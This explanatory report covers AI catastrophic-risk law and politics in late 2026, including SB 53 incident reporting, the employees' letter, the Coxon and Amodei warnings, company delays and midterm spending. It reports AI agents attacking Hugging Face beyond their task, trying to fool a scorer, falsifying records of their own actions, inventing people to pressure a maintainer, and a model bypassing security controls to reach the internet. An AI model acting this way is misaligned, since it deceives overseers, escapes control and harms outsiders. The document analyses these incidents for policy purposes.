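Catastrophe comes up mainly in the speeches that accompanied California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argued that more oversight was necessary as the public learned of AI's potential risks to humanity, according to CIO Dive. The laws define a "covered AI audit" as a check on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, which could be a law on discrimination as easily as one on catastrophe. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write "advanced safety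 standards", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

The final laws set rules for auditors but don't require anyone to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The incentive to do so is modest. If someone sues over harm from a model, the court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. Both bills were signed one day after Jacob Coxon's viral warning, but the legislature had already passed them, so his posts can't have influenced their contents.

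### Would the Hugging Face attack count?

Of the state laws, only California's was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. California's law, SB 53, covers models that a company uses only internally, so the model that most of the agents ran on is not exempt just because OpenAI never meant to release it. OpenAI does not publish its training figures, but its leading models very probably exceed the law's threshold.

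The attack matches the kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, since it was a cyberattack with no meaningful human supervision by agents that had slipped out of their developer's control. It was far too small to match the scale. That does not settle whether OpenAI had to report it, because SB 53 has a separate definition of a critical safety incident. It covers:

- tampering with, or theft of, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that causes death or injury;
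- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually materialised;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt, and no known estimate puts the damage close to $1 billion, so only deception could make the attack reportable. The agents spent days looking for ways to fool a scorer they believed OpenAI was running, and some falsified records of their own actions. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception, so that exclusion probably doesn't apply. It is harder to judge whether the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents cooperated on an attack they knew was outside their task, which is fairly good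 evidence that it did. A company could answer that the agents wanted a passing mark and did limited damage. It seems more likely than not that OpenAI had to report the attack, but a decision not to would have been defensible.

The same test leads to some odd results. The agent in the British government's evaluation that invented several people to pressure a software maintainer would not qualify on this ground, because it deceived an outsider, not its developer. Loss of control doesn't qualify either unless someone is injured or the damage becomes catastrophic, however many computers the agents break into.

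This gap was partly deliberate. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to SB 53 limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. New York's legislature included a similar clause in the June 2025 version of its bill. Both clauses fit the Hugging Face attack much better than any provision now in force in the United States, but neither was in the laws that the two states' governors eventually signed.

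If the New York and Illinois laws had already been in effect, the question of deception would have been the same, but the deadline would have been harder to delay. California's 15 days start when a developer discovers the incident, so a company that fails to understand its own alerts gets more time. Illinois's 72 hours start when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and New York has a similar rule. OpenAI had received several alerts before it understood what its agents had done. However, New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which might exclude an unreleased research model.

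Europe's code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack. OpenAI probably had to report the part played by the minority of agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, because a version of that model was already on sale. It is less clear whether it had to report the research model's part, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission could not fine developers under these provisions until August, after the attack had ended.

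If Biden's order had survived, it would have required OpenAI to share safety test results, but it contained no general duty to report incidents. SB 813 and AB 1405 would have made no difference.

OpenAI told the public about the attack soon after discovering its role. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it also filed a report under SB 53, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Newsom's office seems to have noticed the gap in the definition. According to Mondaq, Newsom signed an order on 18 September 2026 telling officials to advise him by mid-November on extending incident reports to loss-of-control events, and on a government-verified "kill switch".

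### Laws about present harms

Most AI laws are not about catastrophe. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that state laws and proposals mostly concern bias, discrimination or deceiving consumers. By mid-2025, Ballotpedia had counted 47 states with at least one law on deepfakes. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted around 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025. Only two of that year's laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, were built around catastrophic risk.

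These counts are crude because a resolution to set up a study group can carry as much weight as a ban, so comparing individual laws is more useful.

| Law | Subject | Proposed and adopted | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, US | Sexual images published without consent, including AI fakes | June 2024, May 2025 | Two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor |
| SB 243, California | Companion chatbots | January 2025, October 2025 | Users can sue for $1,000 per violation, or for their actual losses if higher |
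| Local Law 144, New York City | Bias in hiring software | February 2020, December 2021 | $1,500 per violation |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Manipulation, social scoring and some uses of biometric data, among others | April 2021, June 2024 | €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Catastrophe and other large-scale harms | Late 2023, June 2024 | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover |
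| SB 53, California | Catastrophe | January 2025, September 2025 | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, New York | Catastrophe | March 2025, December 2025 | $3 million |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which passed the House of Representatives by 409 votes to 2, makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, whether real or AI-generated. Websites must remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Congress had passed no comparable law on catastrophic risk when Illinois enacted SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker complained as he signed the bill that Congress and the president were unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*.

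Neither subject has a clear advantage in speed. SB 53 and SB 243 each took between eight and nine months in the same legislature in the same year, though SB 53 took about twenty months if counted from the introduction of SB 1047. Illinois looks very fast, since Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) records only eight days between passage in the Senate and final adoption. But by then its legislators had two other states' texts to copy. Colorado's broad 2024 law on discrimination by AI may have been the quickest, at about five weeks, but legislators postponed it before it took effect.

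The harshest penalties are for present harms. Of the laws covered here, only the TAKE IT DOWN Act carries prison sentences, and the EU AI Act's highest fines are for prohibited practices. But some laws on present harms are weak. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain hiring software, and the state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city was enforcing it ineffectively.

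### Did catastrophe crowd anything out?

The three states that passed catastrophe laws have also legislated on AI's present harms. That doesn't fit the distraction hypothesis, which would predict less action on such harms from legislatures that take up catastrophe. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* notes that California has also adopted laws on deepfakes, children's online safety and automated decisions. New York regulated companion chatbots in the same year that it passed the RAISE Act. Illinois banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment in 2024 and AI therapy in 2025, before passing its catastrophe law.

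The EU's history supports the same conclusion. The Commission proposed bans on practices such as social scoring in 2021, two years before the extinction statement. Late in 2023, when warnings of catastrophe were at their height, negotiators added the systemic-risk rules, but they also kept the bans and raised the fines for breaking them.

None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. States that regulate one kind of AI risk are probably more willing to regulate in general, which could mask a small amount of distraction. Counting laws also leaves out the staff time and political favours that legislation uses up, and perhaps California would have passed a stronger law on hiring software if it had not spent two years on frontier models. But where laws on present harms stalled, there is usually a simpler explanation. Colorado postponed its law after businesses complained about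 the cost of compliance, a complaint they would have made even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The legislative evidence therefore counts against a large distraction effect, though it can't exclude a small one.

The two kinds of law also mostly bind different companies. SB 53 applies to a handful of developers with enormous computing budgets, while rules on hiring software affect thousands of ordinary employers, who have their own lobbyists. A legislator can support a catastrophe law without upsetting many local businesses, which could make such laws easier to pass without making the others harder to pass.

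### Is disclosure enough?

A more serious criticism is that the catastrophe laws do little about catastrophe. Each company writes its own framework and chooses its own danger thresholds. It must follow the framework, but can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. None of these laws lets a state block a model's release because the model is too dangerous, which SB 1047 would in effect have allowed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general.

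Supporters reply, with some justification, that governments can't write good rules for a technology they know little about, and that disclosure is how they learn. A voluntary safety plan is only a promise, but under SB 53 a company can be fined for breaking its plan or for making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law also requires a yearly review of whether its definitions still cover the right models and companies. In 1986, after the Bhopal disaster, Congress required American factories to publish their releases of toxic chemicals, and reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Some of that fall had other causes, including changes in companies' accounting, but local campaigners and regulators did use the figures.

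That precedent depended on the public seeing each factory's numbers. The AI laws require companies to publish their frameworks and summaries of their tests, but keep individual incident reports secret, even though companies' accounts of incidents are the ones that most need checking. Nearly everything outsiders know about the Hugging Face attack comes from what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to publish and from investigators OpenAI chose to let in.

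Disclosure laws have so far had a mixed record of leading to stronger rules. Illinois took California's text and added compulsory audits, as supporters would hope. New York's legislature had approved fines of up to $30 million and a broader duty to report incidents, but then accepted California's weaker terms. The amendments also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A modest first law can become a minimum for other states or the most that companies will accept, and California's SB 53 had served as both in less than a year.

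## What did governments do after the warnings of autumn 2026?

Governments mostly discussed and drafted measures. By 4 December 2026, after five months of hacking disclosures, extinction warnings and requests for regulation from AI companies, the US Congress had passed no law on catastrophic risk. California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September, but its legislature had approved them before the most widely read of the warnings appeared. The clearest changes were companies' voluntary measures and politicians' promises for 2027.

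| Date (2026) | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Demis Hassabis proposes a body to review powerful models before release | Proposal |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents attacked Hugging Face | Incident |
| Late July | Over 1,000 AI company employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | Warning and request |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic | Warning |
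| 9 September | Governor Newsom signs California's laws on AI auditors | Binding |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes his first essay on slowing down | Warning and proposal |
| 14 September | President Trump rejects new guardrails | Refusal |
| 18 September | Newsom orders advice on loss-of-control reports and a "kill switch" | Binding on state officials |
| 23 September | Amodei and Sam Altman brief the UN Security Council | Talk |
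| 25 September | The US announces an AI incident channel with China | Diplomatic agreement |
| 29 September | Trump and six chief executives sign the White House accord | Voluntary |
| 3 November | Democrats win control of Congress | Election |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay reveals a delay in training | Voluntary |
| 2 December | Senator Bernie Sanders calls AI a national emergency | Talk |

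### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that leading companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could improve faster than people can understand or control them. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to coordinate a slowdown. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

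In their open letter, employees at frontier AI labs asked for preparations but did not call for a change to the current pace, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. He thinks this is why so many people could sign it. The organisers also avoided the word "pause" and did not spell out the threat of extinction. The headline of a CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), goes further than the letter did.

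The signatories were very different from those of the 2023 Pause letter. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei, four of his co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer among them. The letter is good evidence that many people in the industry expect automated research soon, but not that they agree on a remedy. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction.

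OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt. He said the attack on Hugging Face had raised long-term questions about how to do so.

### Why Coxon's resignation drew so much attention

Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In his posts of 8 September he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly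 on track" to have one, according to NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End*.

Both men were talking about future systems. Hubinger called the risk from present models low. Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. These qualifications got much less attention than the original posts.

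People had several reasons to take Coxon more seriously than an outside campaigner. Speaking out had cost him his shares in Anthropic. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left after four months, two months before they would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. (NDTV wrongly says he worked there for three years.) He could also report what colleagues said in private, and colleagues who still worked there confirmed it under their own names.

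That confirmation is strong evidence for his claim that people building AI are frightened of it, but much weaker evidence that their fear is justified. Coxon's posts, as the press reported them, did not reveal a secret test result, and he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He and Hubinger based their predictions on arguments that outsiders could also read, though they had a better view of how fast the technology was moving.

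Making a personal sacrifice to leave a company can't be the whole explanation either. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose his OpenAI shares when he left in 2024. Neither departure set off anything like the reaction in Congress that followed Coxon's posts. The main difference was probably timing. By September 2026, AI agents had broken into real companies, so even readers who doubted the prediction had heard of something resembling its first step.

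### Amodei's first essay and the people who disagreed

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) four days after Coxon's posts, but gave two other reasons for it. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other reason was the Hugging Face attack. He also wrote that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so there would have been little to do with the extra time.

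Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of that coordination would need government support because it is legally difficult, presumably under competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. He stressed that "pacing does not mean halting" training or technical progress.

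Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the proposal, but Trump did not. He had already said on 10 September that he was not concerned about AI causing human extinction, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). On 14 September he blamed a "SICK conspiracy" for public concern about advanced models and data centres, and said only China was happy about it, The Straits Times reported. China's state-run Global Times, however, described the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, as quoted in Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

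Trump and Amodei agree that it would be bad for China to take the lead, but they disagree on whether America's lead is large enough to give up some of it for safety. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, which is enough for a delay of weeks but not for a long one unless China slowed down too.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warnings as well-crafted tweets expressing fear of data centres and change, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). He thought competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with government could deal with the risks. Michael was not a neutral judge of Anthropic's staff, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, Anthropic had sued, and the department was moving its classified work to other suppliers. But the top Democrat on a congressional committee,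 who had no such quarrel, made a similar argument. "I think he's wrong," the Democrat said of Coxon, adding that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

### Bills and speeches

That remark appears in Solender (2026), *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, an Axios report published three days after Coxon's posts. By then, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Republican leaders showed no sign of hurrying, and the House had only four working days left before the election. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centres.

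The proposals varied enormously in ambition.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch bill | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Make developers keep the ability to turn models off; let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown | Introduced |
| Superintelligence ban, US | Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | Pause advanced AI until a federal regulator sets safety limits; permanently ban systems that surpass human intelligence; dissolve companies that break the law | Introduced; Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January |
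| Superintelligence ban, UK | Alex Sobel (Labour) | Ban any system that could "disempower state authorities" | Unveiled in September |
| Catastrophic risk bill | Ted Cruz and John Thune (Republicans), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Regulate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI | In drafting in September |

The two bans would be hard to apply. AI already surpasses people at many tasks, so a regulator enforcing the Sanders and Casar bill would have to decide how many tasks a system must do better than people to count as surpassing human intelligence. Sobel's definition, as reported by Common Dreams, concerns what a system could do to a government. That is closer to what people fear, but a regulator would have to show that a system had the capability before the system used it. British bills from individual MPs, like Sobel's, rarely become law unless the government makes time for them.

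The Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar draft may have been the most significant of the four drafts in September, because Thune led the Senate and Cruz chaired the committee that would handle such a bill. Cruz and Thune's involvement shows that some senior Republicans did not share Trump's view of the subject.

The warnings also reached the UN Security Council, which Altman and Amodei briefed on 23 September, the Associated Press reported. The briefing did not commit any government to act, and neither did Sanders's speech to the Senate on 2 December. He said AI threatened "the very future existence of the human race", according to Common Dreams, and answered those who call him an alarmist with "I would rather be safe than sorry." He also suggested that recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email might be the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns, but the Common Dreams report gives no evidence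 that AI caused the disruptions.

### What was binding on 4 December

The most prominent official response was the White House accord of 29 September, which nobody can enforce. Amodei, Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed it with Trump. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), it relies mainly on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits, though it leaves room for regulation later. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

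Four days earlier, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and a continuing dialogue on the technology. This was the closest any response came to answering the July letter, since it was at least international. But it places no limit on any developer, and reporting incidents does not give governments a way to pace progress.

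Some officials used powers they already had. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of incidents involving its models, ITWeb reports. A subpoena requires a company only to hand over information. Bonta also joined more than 20 other state attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate large AI models, a request with no legal force. At the end of September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. An investigation may lead to a penalty, a settlement or no action.

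California's auditor laws and Newsom's order of 18 September placed no new duty on developers. Trump ordered the federal government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

AI developers therefore had no new federal duties as of 4 December. The binding US rules on catastrophic risk were the state laws passed before September, and only California's had taken effect.

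### What companies did on their own

OpenAI slowed down first, largely for reasons unrelated to public warnings. In August it paused some work on its Astra model after tests suggested that the model might reach a critical level of hacking ability. In September it delayed training of its most powerful models because an internal model had bypassed security controls and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

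Anthropic's delay was different because no incident prompted it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said Anthropic needed the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

Anthropic delayed only one stage of training for one model, according to the Associated Press story carried as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It kept selling its existing models and had released new ones three weeks earlier. Common Dreams wrongly described the delay as "halting development" of Anthropic's most advanced models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".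 StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) also uses a stronger verb than Amodei, who writes "delayed" in the passage it quotes.

Losing six weeks matters in an industry where, as Amodei notes, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but the loss is small compared with how much faster Anthropic has become. METR, whose researchers reviewed the company's internal data at its invitation, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company moving twice as fast could lose six weeks in a year and still make far more progress than it did the year before.

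Outsiders also can't verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It also notes that the announcement was not entirely new, because Anthropic had told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in a filing on 26 October. That filing makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The post accepts that Anthropic probably moved something.

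Anthropic announced a second restriction on the same day. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. The restriction exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies. Embedded evaluators could check those decisions if they had enough access. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks they don't yet have the access Amodei promised in September. He says Anthropic and OpenAI have both let evaluators in but have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

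Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay that day. They proposed shared safety standards and adjustable limits on how intelligent AI systems may become.

### Which warnings caused which responses?

Several responses began too early for Coxon to have caused them. Axios reported that the FTC investigation was already under way when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. California's legislators had already finished with the auditor bills, Hassabis had proposed his standards body, and more than a thousand employees had signed the July letter. Sobel's bill probably began too early as well, since Time seems to have reported it on the day Coxon resigned. Amodei had been complaining about the pace of government even earlier. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from before the autumn, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character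 who needs a whole day to say hello.

Other responses were mainly reactions to the hacking incidents, and officials would have had good reason for them even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Bonta's subpoena concerns incidents at OpenAI, and the attorneys general wrote to Congress after the reports of breaches. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, demanded that OpenAI provide details of the Hugging Face attack. Newsom's order on loss-of-control reports addresses a gap that the attack exposed.

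The extinction warnings probably did the most to cause the sudden concern in Congress. Solender dates the frenzy to Coxon's posts, which came seven weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, and the members who spoke up were mostly quoting or answering the posts. Congress is normally away in August, which might explain some of the delay, but House members responded to Coxon even though the House was also in recess the week Coxon resigned. The most likely explanation is that the hacks made the warning believable and the warning gave politicians a reason to talk about the hacks. Hawley's inquiry fits this explanation because it was about events in July but became public in the same week as Coxon's posts.

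The accord is the hardest case to explain. Trump rejected new guardrails on 14 September, then signed the AI safety accord 15 days later. Amodei had called for outside evaluators on 12 September, and Altman soon backed him. The accord recommends similar steps, as Amodei points out, so their request probably affected its content. Trump may have wanted to be seen doing something because of the attention Coxon had attracted, but a voluntary accord also suited his wish to avoid regulation. Drafts or testimony from the negotiators would help to separate these motives.

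What prompted Amodei to speak is equally uncertain. He cited the acceleration and the Hugging Face attack, and an essay of that length is difficult to write from scratch in four days. Coxon's resignation may still have persuaded him to publish when he did.

### What the next Congress could do

The midterm elections changed the prospects for legislation more than any warning did. As a result of the elections, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote. The warnings probably had little effect on the outcome, because few voters ranked AI among their main concerns and the campaign debate on AI was mostly about data centres. Many Democrats had already said in September that they would take up AI regulation in 2027 if they won.

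Two of the three elements of Kingdon's policy window are at least partly in place. Most legislators who speak about AI now accept there is a problem, although the anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong would normally become a committee chair in January. There are also plenty of proposals. AP lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports, transparency rules and a kill switch. Members have not agreed which of these to combine, whether a federal law should override state laws, or whether to create a new Senate committee for AI.

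Amodei has outlined a federal law to fill part of this gap. It would require risk assessments, testing by the government or government-licensed organisations, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how quickly each new model could be used to build the next, a limit Tech Trenches gives as 60 to 90 days. His last and most demanding principle would let the government block the training or release of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which none of the state laws allows. He also argues that states should remain free to go further in most areas and that complying with the federal law should not protect a company from being sued.

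Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts that risk assessments would constrain a company that wanted to evade them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate one for its own use.

Political will at the White House is the element most clearly missing. A bill needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and he has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats could match their proposals to the legislative framework the White House published in March. That framework covers children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, according to AP's summary. A bill on those subjects might get Trump's signature without addressing catastrophic risk.

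Supporters of regulation have some reason for optimism. A few Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI down. Nat Purser, whose institute favours compulsory audits, thinks a federal law is more likely than it was a year ago, partly because states have passed their own. The advocacy group Irreplaceable has started a campaign of at least $1 million to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Birkland's work on disasters suggests that organised groups like this matter.

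Greg Jensen, an investment chief at the hedge fund Bridgewater, expects governments to do nothing until AI starts killing people, but he may be too pessimistic about modest measures. Compulsory incident reporting is already in California's law, has support in Congress, and would cost the companies far less than a limit on training. It looks like the easiest of the proposals to pass, while the Sanders and Casar ban looks like the hardest.

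## Who pays for the warnings, who gains from them, and where has the money gone?

A few donors, most of whom made their money in technology, pay for much of the public warning about AI, and some of them gain when AI companies do well. In the 2026 midterm elections, the main political network on their side slightly outspent the industry's. Philanthropic funding for AI safety research is on course to roughly triple that year. The record gives little support to the common accusation that AI companies raise the alarm to get rules that would crush smaller rivals, though a narrower version of it fits Anthropic fairly well.

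### The donors

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the couple gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute a decade ago and $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021.

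Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave about $9 million in two general grants in 2022 and 2023 to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement. The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the movement, puts the total at more than $12 million, which is plausible, though it gives no breakdown. The Future of Life Institute depends much less on Coefficient. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the institute tokens worth about $665 million at the time.

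Some of the money pays for people who advise politicians. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Few congressional offices had anyone else who knew much about AI, so the fellows probably had more influence than their number suggests, though they didn't have to agree with the donor who paid them and legislators could ignore their advice.

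A non-profit close to the AI safety movement is also spending $10 million on journalism about AI (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). This doesn't show that the coverage is biased, but readers should know who paid for it.

In "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors studied how AI safety grew by looking at its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in extinction risk and effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) merged into one community, whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student might discover the subject on a forum, get career advice from the same community, and take a job producing research that the forum discusses.

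In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grants writes that when an organisation should exist and doesn't, creating it is part of the job. Coefficient recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. This speed makes sense if the danger is close, but it also means a few people's beliefs can shape a whole field.

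This could explain how a mistaken belief might survive in AI safety for a long time. It doesn't show that the belief in extinction risk is mistaken, and some of the most influential people who hold that belief, including Hinton and Bengio, made their careers outside AI safety.

### Campaigns about children and jobs

Organisations that worry about extinction are now paying for campaigns that barely mention it. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) describes an $8 million advertising campaign that the Future of Life Institute launched in February 2026. One advertisement is about whether children will grow up with real friends and teachers, and another is a tribute to the people who built America. The message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues would support roughly this approach.

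Irreplaceable, the group that wants to freeze frontier development, has made a similar choice. The group's *Our Plan* starts from anger about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and children, and aims for binding federal rules by 2030. Its three demands are preventing systems that pose existential risks, more public control over AI, and a fairer economy.

Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports a sceptic's charge that Irreplaceable is astroturf, a fake grassroots movement. Protos says the group pays organisers $2,000 a week, names no donors on its website, and has a strategist who also works for the Center for AI Safety. It also cites an announcement describing Irreplaceable as originating from the center.

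Paying organisers is normal, and the group's partners in its October walkout included National Nurses United and the Sunrise Movement, which have many supporters of their own. The complaint about donors is stronger, because a campaign that attacks companies for deciding AI's future in private ought to disclose who funds it.

Joint campaigns also make it harder to distinguish money spent on preventing catastrophe from money spent on present harms. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. If money meant for preventing extinction pays for advertisements about chatbots and children, it may be subsidising the causes that critics said it was displacing.

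### The midterm money

The main opposing money came through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that launched in August 2025 and wanted light federal regulation and an end to stricter state laws. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network's donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife. The network also has a non-profit that can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors.

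Supporters of regulation set up a rival network, Public First, a few months later. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that the money not be used in elections. That condition has limited force, because a donation that covers other costs can free up money for elections.

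| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| The Alex Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report published after the election. In mid-October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) put Leading the Future's spending lower, at $28.4 million. Late spending could account for some of the difference, and the two reports may have counted different committees or types of spending, so we can't be certain how much more Public First spent than Leading the Future.

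The most expensive fight was over Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. He lost the June primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so Leading the Future got little for the $8 million it spent. The network also lost donors over the race. OpenAI staff were angry, and Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. A spokesperson for Conway said Conway would not donate again.

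Leading the Future then avoided close contests. Sledge calculates that by late October only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. The group's high success rate therefore mostly reflects its choice of safe seats. It even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the kill switch bill.

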